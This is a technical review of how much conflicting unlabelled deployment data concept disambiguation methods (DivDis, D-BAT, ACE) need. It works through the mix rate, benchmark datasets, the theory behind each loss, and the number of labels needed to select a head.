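# How much decorrelated deployment data concept disambiguation methods need

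## The problem and how the fraction of conflicting inputs is measured

Concept disambiguation is the problem of identifying the intended rule when two or more rules fit a classifier's labelled examples equally well. Methods for solving it train several classifiers on the same labels, push them to give different answers on unlabelled inputs from the setting where the system will be used, and then ask a person which classifier follows the intended rule. These methods need inputs for which the rules give different answers. Such inputs can be rare in practice, so it matters how small their share can get before the methods fail.

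*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses cows and camels to illustrate the problem. Suppose every cow in a set of labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background both score perfectly on these photographs. But given a photograph of a cow in the desert, the first classifier outputs "cow" and the second outputs "camel".

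In this example, "animal" and "background" are the two competing concepts, where a concept is a rule that assigns a label to each input. The labelled photographs are the source data, and the unlabelled photographs that come in after training are the deployment data, which most papers call target data or unlabelled data. An input is conflicting if two concepts that fit the source data give it different labels, as they do for the cow in the desert. When the source data contain no conflicting inputs, the correlation between the concepts is complete.

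### Why the source labels leave the question open

Under complete correlation, more labels of the same kind do not help, because both classifiers would also get another thousand photographs of cows on grass right. Testing on held-out source photographs does not help for the same reason. Lee and colleagues formalize this with the set of all functions whose error on the source distribution is below some small threshold. Any two functions in that set make nearly identical predictions on source data, so accuracy measured there cannot separate them.

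Ordinary training (the papers call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) still tends to find a function that uses the easier feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes by that feature alone. The paper introduces MNIST-CIFAR, a set of images in which a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label. Each image stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Zeros always appear with cars, and ones always appear with trucks.

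Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on this task using only the digit. When Shah and colleagues randomly swapped the photographs between images, the networks' outputs stayed essentially the same. When they swapped the digits, performance fell to chance. The networks could have learned from the photographs, since a network trained on the cars and trucks alone got 95.4% of them right.

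The preference for simple features can persist even when it lowers accuracy. In a synthetic version of the task, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and several complex features were right every time. The networks relied on the simple feature, which lowered their test accuracy by about five percentage points. Training several networks independently and combining them did not help, because they all relied on the same feature.

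Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used a version with ten digits and ten kinds of photograph, and the networks again relied mainly on the digit. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) did find networks that attend to the photograph, using a procedure that treats the top-ranked components of a network's weights as its most important features. These networks can therefore learn the harder concept, but default training doesn't lead them to it.

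When a model learns to tell cows from camels, the background is probably the easier feature, since a patch of green or yellow is enough to identify it. Shah and colleagues conjecture that misleading features are simple in general. If this conjecture is right, ordinary training will tend to produce models that use the wrong concept in the cases where people care about the difference.

### Learning both concepts, then choosing one

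The methods have two stages. In the first, they train several classifiers that all fit the source labels but differ on the deployment data. In the second, a person supplies a little extra information, and the method keeps the classifier that matches it.

Three methods account for most of the evidence. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate), uses one network with several output layers, or heads, and trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions on deployment data. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which trains separate models one after another and penalises agreement on every deployment input. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which trains heads to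 disagree only on the deployment inputs where they already disagree most.

The unlabelled photographs serve a different purpose in each stage. In the first stage, they provide inputs on which the two heads can disagree. A photograph of a cow in the desert is useful even without a label, because two heads that must differ on it can do so if one uses the animal and the other uses the background. If the deployment data contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, two heads that correctly follow the two concepts always agree, so any pressure to differ pushes them away from those concepts.

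In the second stage, Lee and colleagues use the same deployment photographs as candidates for labelling. They rank the photographs by how far apart the heads' predictions are and ask a person to label the top few (16 in most of their experiments). They also try labelling photographs at random, which is less efficient because many of the labels go to photographs on which the heads agree. A third option needs no deployment labels. A person looks at heat maps showing which part of a source image each head relies on, and picks the head that relies on the cow.

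*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the first stage is the critical one, because a person cannot choose a concept that no head has learned. A comparison by Lee and colleagues supports this. On a bird-recognition task with complete correlation, a pair of independently trained classifiers got 34.8% of images right in the hardest category. Letting a person choose between the two raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis, which also has two heads but includes the first stage, reached 82.4%.

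### Mix rate, spurious ratio and correlation

Daniels and colleagues define the mix rate as the probability that the concepts disagree on an input drawn from the deployment distribution. With two concepts, this is the fraction of conflicting deployment inputs. Suppose 1,000 photographs come in after training and divide as follows.

| | On grass | On sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 450 | 50 | 500 |
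| Camel | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The 50 cows on sand and the 50 camels on grass are the conflicting inputs, so the mix rate is 100/1,000, or 0.1. With more than two concepts, Daniels and colleagues count an input as conflicting if any two of them disagree.

Benoit and colleagues instead measure the spurious ratio, which is the fraction of inputs on which the unintended concept gives the same label as the intended one. Here it is 900/1,000. For two concepts, the spurious ratio is one minus the mix rate.

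Other work uses the correlation between the two concepts, which is 1 − 2*r* at a mix rate of *r* if both concepts are balanced, meaning that each concept's two labels occur equally often. If each concept's output is written as +1 or −1, it has mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation is the average product of the two outputs. The product is +1 where the concepts agree and −1 where they conflict, so its average is (1 − *r*) − *r*.

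| Mix rate | Conflicting inputs per 1,000 | Spurious ratio | Correlation (balanced concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |

The last column is wrong when the concepts are unbalanced. If 90% of the photographs show cows and 90% show grass, and the two are independent, the mix rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The correlation is zero, but the formula gives 0.64. In general, if a share *p* of inputs are cows and a share *q* are on grass, the concepts are independent at a mix rate of *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. This matters for any method that assumes the concepts are independent.

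Strictly speaking, "decorrelated" deployment data have a mix rate near 0.5, at least for balanced concepts. At that rate, half of the animals a camera photographs would be standing on the wrong ground. The practical question is about much lower rates, where the concepts remain strongly correlated and only a few inputs distinguish them.

The DivDis paper plots accuracy against a "mix ratio" that describes the labelled source data. At 0 these data are completely correlated, and at 1 they have the same distribution as the deployment data, which stay decorrelated throughout. The curve therefore shows how accuracy changes as labelled conflicts become available. It is easily misread as showing how many conflicting inputs the method needs, but it doesn't measure the effect of scarce conflicts in the unlabelled data.

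### The test sets

MNIST-CIFAR is the easiest test set to control. Its source data are the zero-car and one-truck images above, and its conflicting inputs pair zeros with trucks and ones with cars. An experimenter can set any mix rate by changing how often each digit is paired with each photograph. A related set replaces the CIFAR photographs with Fashion-MNIST clothing images. HappyFaces similarly pairs facial expressions with written words.

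The other common datasets adapt older benchmarks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds, with 95% of the birds in the training data on the matching background. Lee and colleagues made Waterbirds-CC (the suffix "-CC" stands for complete correlation) by deleting the remaining 5%, and they used the original validation set, without labels, as deployment data.

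That choice fixed the mix rate at 0.5. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports 1,199 images in the validation set, of which 599 are conflicting (466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land). The rate is this high because Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds to measure accuracy on the rare combinations, and had no reason to imitate a real deployment. A random split, which they note is typical, would have put about 60 conflicting images in the validation set. Standard results on Waterbirds-CC therefore use a generous mix rate, about ten times what a random split would give.

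CelebA-CC uses photographs of celebrities. In Daniels and colleagues' version, the label is hair colour and the competing concept is gender, and the source data contain only blond women and dark-haired men. Lee and colleagues use the same name for four tasks with other pairs of attributes, such as an open mouth and lipstick, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

In the hair-colour version, the mix rate also doesn't show how uneven the two kinds of conflict are. In the validation counts that *Mind the GAP* lists, the conflicting inputs are 8,535 non-blond women and 182 blond men. The mix rate is 0.44, which would give a correlation of 0.12 if the concepts were balanced, but the actual correlation is about 0.32. When Daniels and colleagues lower the mix rate to 0.1, they keep the two kinds of conflict in the same proportion, which leaves roughly 98 non-blond women and 2 blond men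 in every 1,000 photographs.

MultiNLI-CC does the same with text. Each input is a pair of sentences, and the label records whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The competing concept is whether the input contains a negation word such as "never", which is common in the contradictions. Lee and colleagues keep all three labels. Daniels and colleagues merge the two labels other than contradiction, so that both concepts have two values and the mix rate is the fraction of inputs on which they conflict. Their conflicts are also lopsided, with about 94% of one kind.

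### The scores

At low mix rates, average accuracy (the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly) can be high even when the classifier uses the wrong concept. A classifier that uses only the background gets 900 of the 1,000 photographs in the table right, and it would score 99% on a test set with a mix rate of 0.01. Benoit and colleagues avoid this problem in their MNIST-CIFAR experiments by testing on separate data with a mix rate of 0.5. A classifier that uses the wrong concept scores 50% on that data, whatever the mix rate of the unlabelled training data.

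Average accuracies also differ between papers because papers weight the groups differently. Sagawa and colleagues compute accuracy for each combination of bird and background, then weight the four results by their share of the training data. Under that weighting, a classifier that used only the background would score 95% on Waterbirds, even though the bird and background conflict in half of the test images.

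Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of the four cells. The background classifier scores zero on it because it gets every cow on sand wrong. With ordinary training on the original Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is noisier than average accuracy because it can depend on a small group. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so if a model's true accuracy on them is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of about three points.

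Both of these scores concern only the intended concept. To test whether the method has also found the other concept, Daniels and colleagues use test labels to match each head to a concept, then average the accuracy over both. This score has a high baseline. If both heads learn only the background, they classify the background correctly on every input and the animal correctly on every non-conflicting input, for an average of 1 − *r*/2. At a test mix rate of 0.1, that average is 95%, so even a perfect method can improve on it by only five points. On a balanced test set, the same failure scores 75%, which leaves 25 points to gain.

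## Theory: what fraction each training objective assumes

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all train their heads by minimising a loss with a source part and a deployment part. The source part is low when every head fits the source labels, and the deployment part is low when the heads differ on the deployment data. The three methods define "differ" in different ways, each suited to a different mix rate.

Ideally, one head computes the animal and the other computes the background. We call these two heads the true pair. Both concepts fit the source labels perfectly, so the true pair always has the lowest possible source loss. But it may not have the lowest possible deployment loss, in which case training can push the heads away from the true pair even if they start there.

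### The three losses

The source part is the same in all three methods. For each labelled photograph, each head contributes the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. With natural logarithms, this contribution is 0.01 for a probability of 0.99 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

DivDis adds the mutual information between the heads' predictions on deployment data, which measures how well one head's output predicts the other's. Write P(*u*, *v*) for the share of deployment inputs that head 1 labels *u* and head 2 labels *v*, and P₁(*u*) and P₂(*v*) for the shares of each head taken alone. The mutual information is the sum, over the four combinations of labels, of

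P(*u*, *v*) × ln [ P(*u*, *v*) / (P₁(*u*) × P₂(*v*)) ]

This sum is zero exactly when the heads are statistically independent. For two heads that use both labels equally often, it reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when they always agree or always disagree. Lee and colleagues' published code estimates the shares one batch at a time by averaging the heads' probabilities and the products of those probabilities.

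Minimizing mutual information alone has a degenerate solution, because a head that outputs "cow" for every deployment photograph is independent of any other head. DivDis therefore has an optional label-balance term, which compares the share of each label in a head's predictions with a preset share, usually the one in the source data. The full loss is the source loss plus weighted mutual-information and label-balance terms. Both weights were 10 in the MNIST-CIFAR experiments.

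Lee and colleagues decided against the more direct approach of rewarding every disagreement, because a head can disagree with another head everywhere just by outputting the opposite label while still using the same feature.

D-BAT does reward every disagreement. Suppose the first model gives "cow" a probability of *a* on some deployment photograph and the second model gives it *b*. The probability that they disagree is *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*, and D-BAT's deployment loss is the average of

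−ln [ *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b* ]

over all deployment photographs. If both models give "cow" a probability of 0.99, the photograph contributes 3.92. If the second model gives it 0.01 instead, the contribution drops to 0.02. A weight, α, sets how much this counts against the source loss.

Pagliardini and colleagues derive D-BAT's loss from a worst case. The first model's error on the deployment data is unknown because that data has no labels. But if some function is right on both the source and the deployment data, then this error cannot exceed the first model's largest disagreement, on the deployment data, with any function that fits the source labels. D-BAT searches for the function that attains this upper bound, but that function need not be the intended concept.

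The models are trained one after the other because training both at once was unstable. The order affects the result. Daniels and colleagues point out that if neither concept is much simpler than the other, the first model may use a mixture of the two, and a second model that disagrees with that mixture doesn't have to match either concept.

ACE penalises agreement between heads on only some of the deployment inputs. The user sets an assumed lower bound on the mix rate, such as 0.1. With two heads, there are two kinds of conflict, because head 1 can predict "cow" while head 2 predicts "camel", or the reverse. Each training step goes as follows:

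1. For every deployment input in the batch, multiply the heads' probabilities to get the probability of each kind of conflict.
2. For each kind, select the *k* inputs with the highest probability. By default the two kinds share the bound equally, so *k* is the batch size times half the bound, rounded down. With 64 images and a bound of 0.1, *k* is 3.
3. Treat the selected inputs as if they had the conflicting labels (these are called pseudo-labels), and average the heads' losses on them.
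4. Update the network's weights with the selection held fixed, then select again on the next batch.

Suppose head 1 gives "cow" 0.9 and head 2 gives "camel" 0.6 on a photograph. The probability of this conflict is 0.54. If that puts the photograph among the top *k*, it contributes −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 = 0.62 to the loss, and the update makes both heads more confident in their different answers. A photograph outside the top *k* contributes nothing, so the heads can agree on it. Daniels and colleagues raise the bound gradually from zero during training, so the heads start with the few inputs on which they already disagree most.

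### When the true pair attains the lowest loss

Daniels and colleagues work out when the true pair minimizes each deployment loss. They call a loss a proper scoring rule if the true pair minimizes it.

For DivDis, the minimum of the mutual information is zero, and the true pair attains it only if the two concepts are independent on the deployment data. If *p*₁(0) is the share of deployment inputs that concept 1 labels 0, and so on, the mix rate of independent concepts given earlier becomes

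*r*\* = *p*₁(0)*p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1)*p*₂(0)

The converse also holds. When the label shares are fixed, the covariance of the two concepts is (*r*\* − *r*)/2, where *r* is the mix rate. It is zero only at *r* = *r*\*, and two binary concepts are independent whenever their covariance is zero. DivDis's mutual-information term therefore passes the test only at *r*\*, which is 0.5 for balanced concepts.

D-BAT's loss is zero only if the two heads disagree with certainty on every deployment input. The true pair does this only at a mix rate of 1, where every input is conflicting. If the true pair is completely certain of its answers, a single photograph of a cow on grass makes the loss infinite, because both heads give the same answer.

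The table gives the deployment losses of the true pair when both concepts are balanced. The mutual information is calculated for heads that are certain of their answers, and the D-BAT loss for heads that give their chosen label a probability of 0.99. The lowest possible D-BAT loss at that confidence is 0.02.

| Mix rate | Mutual information (nats) | D-BAT loss | Agreeing inputs per 1,000 on which independent heads must disagree |
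|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.88 | 490 of 990 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.53 | 400 of 900 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 2.95 | 250 of 750 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0 of 500 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.02 | none exist |

The last column shows what DivDis's loss favours when conflicts are rare. Two balanced heads are independent only if they disagree on half of all inputs, or 500 in every 1,000. At a mix rate of 0.1, the concepts conflict on only 100 of those 1,000. Even if the heads disagree on all of them, they must also disagree on 400 of the 900 inputs where the concepts agree, which are photographs of cows on grass or camels on sand. On each of those 400 photographs, which make up 40% of all deployment inputs and 44% of the agreeing ones, one head must be wrong.

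Unbalanced concepts can be easier for DivDis. In Daniels and colleagues' MultiNLI data at a mix rate of 0.1, *r*\* is 0.21, given the label shares. The true pair's mutual information is then only about 0.11 nats, compared with 0.37 for balanced concepts at the same mix rate. In their CelebA data at 0.1, *r*\* is about 0.4. How serious the mismatch is at a given mix rate can therefore vary between datasets, from mild to serious.

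Even at a mix rate of 1, D-BAT depends on its smooth loss being a good substitute for counting disagreements. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that several losses for a closely related purpose are not Bayes consistent, so minimizing them doesn't guarantee the best value of the quantity they replace. The paper lists D-BAT among the related methods and suggests that its corrected loss could give such methods a sounder theoretical basis. If D-BAT's loss is also inconsistent, the proposition about a mix rate of 1 overstates how well D-BAT performs.

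ACE passes under a much weaker condition. The true pair attains the minimum loss whenever the assumed lower bound for each kind of conflict is no higher than the true rate of that kind. The loss is zero if the heads confidently disagree, in the right direction, on the *k* selected inputs of each kind. The true pair gives every real conflict a conflict probability of 1, so if the deployment data contain at least *k* real conflicts of each kind, the selection contains only real conflicts and the loss is zero. If there are fewer than *k* of any kind, the selection has to include some other input, and the true pair incurs a loss on it.

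The condition must hold for each kind of conflict, which makes it restrictive on lopsided data. At a mix rate of 0.1, the CelebA data contain only about 2 blond men per 1,000 photographs. If the two kinds share the bound equally, a total bound of 0.1 requires 50 of each per 1,000, and the largest total bound that satisfies the condition is 0.004. Daniels and colleagues have a variant for such data that pools the two kinds and selects the most probable conflicts overall. The condition then applies only to the total, so a bound of 0.1 is safe again.

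### A worked case in two dimensions

Benoit and colleagues show how these mismatches move a classifier's decision boundary. Their inputs are points in a square, with both coordinates from −1 to 1. The intended concept labels a point 1 if it is in the right half, and the competing concept labels it 1 if it is in the lower half. The source data fill the upper-left quadrant, where both concepts give 0, and the lower-right quadrant, where both give 1. The other two quadrants contain the conflicting inputs.

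Each classifier is a line through the centre. At 0° from the horizontal it computes the competing concept, and at 90° it computes the intended one. Every line in between also fits the source data. Benoit and colleagues assume that the first classifier has already learned the competing concept, and they ask where the second one ends up. They use a version of DivDis that trains the heads in sequence, so that this question is well defined.

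Their proposition gives the two ends of the range. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT's second classifier is at 90°, which is correct, and DivDis's is at 45°. At a mix rate of 0.5, DivDis's is at 90°, and D-BAT's is at 180°, where it computes the exact opposite of the competing concept and gets all the source labels wrong. In between, the angle for DivDis at mix rate *r* is

90° − arctan [ (2*r* − 1)/*r* ]

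At a mix rate of 0.75, the deployment data include the whole upper-right quadrant, with an area of 1, and a strip of the upper-left quadrant next to the vertical axis, with an area of 1/3. The lower half is the upper half rotated by 180°, so the calculation only needs the upper half. The first classifier labels everything there 0. For independence, the second classifier has to assign the label 1 to half of this region, an area of 2/3. Its line cuts off a triangle in the upper-right quadrant, next to the vertical axis, where it assigns the label 0. This triangle must have an area of 1/3 and its height is 1, so its width is 2/3 and the line is at 90° − arctan(2/3), or about 56°.

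All the points in the triangle are conflicting inputs that the second classifier gets wrong. They make up a third of the conflicting inputs and a quarter of all deployment data. In general, DivDis gets a share of *r* − 0.5 of the deployment data wrong in this setting, because the second classifier has to match the first one's answer on enough conflicting inputs to bring their disagreement down to one half.

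D-BAT's behaviour at intermediate mix rates depends on how certain the classifiers are. In the idealised proof, the second classifier's line jumps to 180° if there are any agreeing inputs. When Benoit and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, the line rotated gradually as they added agreeing inputs. A small neural network showed the same pattern, and D-BAT misclassified source data at mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5.

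The same geometry explains why the two earlier papers favour different measures, each of which suits the deployment data its proponents had in mind. Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure" because minimising it selected the diagonal line in their test. But every deployment input in that test was conflicting, so the mix rate was 1, which suits D-BAT. In Lee and colleagues' version of the task, the deployment data cover all four quadrants evenly, so the mix rate is 0.5 and minimising mutual information selects the correct line.

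The proposition covers only mix rates from 0.5 to 1, because at 0.5 the strip already fills the upper-left quadrant and the construction has no room for more agreeing inputs. It therefore doesn't describe the case of rare conflicts. Below 0.5, DivDis's heads must disagree on some agreeing inputs to be independent, whereas above 0.5 they must agree on some conflicting ones.

### What holds the heads in place when conflicts are rare

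Daniels and colleagues' propositions cover only the deployment losses. In training, the source loss counteracts those losses, and at low mix rates it does so in a helpful direction.

In the straight-line example with a mix rate of 0.1, a line that fits the source data lies between 0° and 90°, so it can disagree with the first classifier only on conflicting inputs. It disagrees most at 90°, on 10% of the deployment data. Mutual information falls as disagreement rises towards 50%, so the intended concept has the lowest mutual information of all the lines that fit the source data. More generally, if two heads keep to the source labels on all agreeing inputs and the concepts are balanced, no pair has lower mutual information than the true pair at any mix rate below 0.5. The same constraint helps D-BAT, because it fixes the loss on the agreeing inputs, and the heads then minimize the total loss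 by disagreeing fully on the conflicting ones.

So the propositions show that when conflicts are rare, DivDis and D-BAT rely on the source labels to keep the heads correct on agreeing deployment inputs. They do not show that the methods must fail in that case. The source labels can fail to keep the heads correct in two ways.

One problem is that the deployment loss has too much weight. Suppose a DivDis head flips its answer on 1% of the agreeing inputs, in both the source and deployment data. At a mix rate of 0.1, this lowers the mutual information by about 0.02 nats. With the weight of 10 that Lee and colleagues used on MNIST-CIFAR, the weighted deployment loss falls by about 0.2. If the head is 99% confident, the source loss rises by about 0.05, so the total loss falls and training favours the error. With a weight of 1, the error would raise the total loss.

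Pagliardini and colleagues describe the same problem for D-BAT. Their best values of α ranged from 1 down to 0.000001, and they prefer smaller values when the deployment data resemble the source data, because strong pressure to disagree could cause the second model to make mistakes. But a small α also weakens the pressure to disagree on the conflicting inputs. Daniels and colleagues expect the best value to depend on the mix rate and know of no principled way to choose it without deployment labels.

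The other way is for the network to tell source inputs from deployment inputs. If the deployment photographs come from a different camera, a head can follow the labels on source images and flip its answers on deployment images. It then has a low source loss and can disagree as much as the deployment loss favours, without learning a second concept. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when separating the two datasets is easier than learning a new feature. They also found that larger networks needed a smaller α, which they attribute to such networks finding these shortcuts more easily.

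### The choice of lower bound in ACE

If its assumed lower bound holds, ACE doesn't push the heads to disagree where the concepts agree, so it doesn't need the source labels to counteract that push. But even if the true pair attains the lowest loss, training may not find it, because other pairs may attain the same loss. Daniels and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary training, which has no deployment loss. The true pair minimizes the ordinary training loss, but so do two copies of the background classifier. Their propositions give a condition that they call "necessary but not sufficient".

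The number of wrong pairs that attain the minimum depends on the bound. Any pair that satisfies a bound of 0.1 also satisfies a bound of 0.05, so lowering the bound can only add pairs. At a bound of zero, ACE selects no inputs, and every pair that fits the source data attains the minimum.

The table applies this to 1,000 deployment photographs at a mix rate of 0.1, with 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass. It assumes that head 1 computes the background and that both heads are correct on agreeing photographs wherever the bound permits.

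| Assumed lower bound | Disagreements required | True pair attains the minimum | Conflicting photographs that head 2 must label by the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 0.02 | 20 | yes | 20 |
| 0.05 | 50 | yes | 50 |
| 0.1 | 100 | yes | 100 |
| 0.5 | 500 | no | 100, plus errors on 400 agreeing photographs |

A bound of 0.02 is safe here, but head 2 can satisfy it by classifying a fifth of the conflicting photographs by animal and the rest by background. A bound of 0.1 rules that out but leaves no margin for error in estimating the mix rate. A bound of 0.5 produces the same 400 errors as DivDis's independence condition. The best bound is therefore the highest one that doesn't exceed the true mix rate, but the user usually doesn't know that rate.

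A low bound is even weaker in the pooled variant. On the CelebA data at a mix rate of 0.1, a pooled bound of 0.09 requires 90 disagreements per 1,000 photographs. The heads can meet it by disagreeing only on non-blond women, and the loss is then zero however they classify the two blond men.

The assumption that heads are correct on agreeing photographs is also optimistic. ACE's loss does not require the selected inputs to be the real conflicts. Two heads that fit the source labels could reach zero loss by disagreeing on 100 blurry photographs instead. Daniels and colleagues list this as one of the method's two fundamental limitations. Disagreement is a weak requirement in general, and Benoit and colleagues prove that there are large sets of mutually diverse classifiers in which none does better than chance.

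The way training searches favours the true pair over its rivals. ACE begins with the inputs on which the heads already disagree most, which works if the initial differences between heads are related to the second concept. It also makes the heads confident on the selected inputs, which pushes their decision boundaries into regions with few data points. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts tend to lie in such regions too. That seems plausible for cows and camels, since few photographs show anything in between, but it is an assumption about the data that the proposition doesn't establish.

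Training in batches is another reason for caution, because the proof treats the deployment data as one fixed set, while ACE selects inputs within each batch, and the number of conflicts varies between batches. With a true mix rate of 0.1 and batches of 64, the pooled variant with a bound of 0.1 selects 7 inputs. About 54% of batches contain fewer than 7 conflicts, and on those ACE trains the heads to disagree on at least one agreeing input, even though the bound equals the true mix rate. With a bound of 0.05, it selects 4 inputs, and only 11% of batches contain fewer than 4 conflicts.

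Daniels and colleagues propose a way to find the bound from unlabelled data. Because ACE averages its loss over the selected inputs, the loss on held-out data should stay roughly level as the bound rises towards the true mix rate, then increase once the selection must include agreeing inputs. The user can train ACE with a range of bounds and keep the highest one before the increase. This takes many training runs, and Daniels and colleagues used the true mix rate and the test results to set their threshold for an increase. The method also requires that the heads cannot easily disagree on agreeing inputs. If a network can disagree on blurry photographs as easily as on real conflicts, its loss stays low after the bound passes the true rate, and the user would choose a bound that is too high.

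## Theory: how many conflicting inputs and labels are needed

The conditions on the three losses are about fractions, but training and labelling use individual inputs. At a mix rate of 0.01, a set of 100 photographs probably contains one conflicting photograph or none, while a set of a million contains about 10,000.

### From a fraction to a count

Suppose *n* photographs come in independently, and each has the same probability *r*, the mix rate, of being a conflict. The expected number of conflicts is *nr*, and the chance of getting none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% at about *n* = 3/*r*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0 and ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −*r* when *r* is small.

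| Mix rate | Expected conflicts in 1,000 inputs | Chance of none in 64 inputs | Inputs for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 250 | under 0.1% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 53% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 94% | 2,995 |

Getting at least ten conflicts with the same confidence takes about 16/*r* inputs, or 1,600 at a mix rate of 0.01. These figures are too low if conflicts come in clusters. For example, fifty photographs of one stray cow on sand count as fifty conflicting inputs, but a network could fit them all by memorising that cow.

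### The rarer direction of conflict

The methods need both kinds of conflict, cows on sand and camels on grass. Suppose the deployment photographs include cows on sand but no camels on grass. A head could then learn the rule "camel only if the photograph shows a camel on sand". This rule labels all the source photographs and every cow on sand correctly, so it fits the data as well as the animal rule does. But it gets every camel on grass wrong, which makes its worst-group accuracy zero.

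Daniels and colleagues list how the conflicts divide by direction in their three realistic datasets, and the proportions are the same at every mix rate. The last column below gives the result of the counting formula for the rarer direction alone.

| Dataset | Split of conflicts at a mix rate of 0.5 | Rarer direction at a mix rate of 0.1 | Inputs for a 95% chance of one rarer conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
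| Balanced | 0.25 / 0.25 | 5% | 59 |
| Waterbirds-CC | 0.40 / 0.10 | 2% | 149 |
| MultiNLI-CC, two labels | 0.47 / 0.03 | 0.6% | 498 |
| CelebA-CC | 0.49 / 0.01 | 0.2% | 1,497 |

At the same mix rate, CelebA-CC takes about 25 times as many inputs as a balanced dataset to produce one example of the rarer conflict. At a mix rate of 0.01 it would take about 15,000 photographs.

### How batch size sets a floor

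ACE selects the inputs for its deployment loss separately in each batch, so it can work only if it selects at least one input per batch. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 deployment inputs for their image and text datasets. The following figures are calculations from those published settings, not experimental results.

If the assumed lower bound is 1%, the default rule gives each direction half of that, multiplies by the batch size of 64 to get 0.32, and rounds down to zero. ACE then selects no inputs, so its deployment loss has no effect. Under this rule, ACE selects inputs only if the bound is at least 2/64, or 3.1%. The pooled variant multiplies the full bound by 64 to get 0.64 and rounds up to one input per batch. That is 1.6% of the batch, so the effective bound is more than 1.5 times the one the user chose.

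If the true mix rate is also 0.01, 53% of batches contain no conflict. In each of those, the pooled variant trains the heads to disagree on an agreeing input, so more than half of its selections are wrong even if the heads rank the inputs perfectly. If ACE still selected one input per batch, batches of 300 would reduce the share of wrong selections to 5% with perfect ranking.

Larger batches need more memory. In their experiments with language models, Daniels and colleagues worked around this by first computing the outputs for a whole batch without gradients, then processing it again in small pieces with gradients. This lets the selection cover more inputs than would fit in memory during ordinary training.

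DivDis and D-BAT don't select inputs, so rounding doesn't affect them. D-BAT's deployment loss is an average over inputs, so its gradient, averaged over many batches, equals the gradient on the full data. Batch composition affects DivDis more, because DivDis computes mutual information from the label shares within each batch. In a batch without conflicts, the heads can lower that loss only by changing their predictions on agreeing inputs.

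### How many labels head selection needs

For the second stage, Lee and colleagues derive a number of labels that is always enough. Let Δ be the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best on the deployment data. To pick the best of *N* heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to label

*m* = 2(ln 2*N* − ln δ) / Δ²

randomly chosen inputs. The proof has three steps:

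1. If every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error, the best head also has the lowest measured error.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples strays from its mean, the chance that a given head's measured error is off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2exp(−*m*Δ²/2).
3. The chance that this happens to any of the *N* heads is at most *N* times as large. Setting that equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

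Two heads that differ on a fraction *r* of inputs have error rates at most *r* apart, so Δ is at most the mix rate when the heads match the two concepts. With two heads and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 35 labels at Δ = 0.5, 876 at 0.1 and 88,000 at 0.01. The number of heads matters much less, since going from 2 heads to 20 raises the number of labels needed by about half.

These numbers are far too high for two clean concepts, where one labelled conflicting input is enough. Hoeffding's inequality allows for some labels favouring one head and some favouring the other. But if one head computes the animal perfectly and the other computes the background perfectly, labels on agreeing inputs match both heads, and every label on a conflicting input matches only the animal head.

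| Mix rate | Random labels, by the formula | Random labels, for a 95% chance of one conflict | Targeted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 876 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 88,000 | 299 | 1 |

On MNIST-CIFAR, Lee and colleagues found that one targeted label selected the better head, and that labelling 32 randomly chosen inputs also worked. If the labeller makes occasional mistakes, a few more targeted labels are an easy precaution. With a 2% error rate, relying on a single label means picking the wrong head 2% of the time, but taking the majority of three reduces this to about 0.1%.

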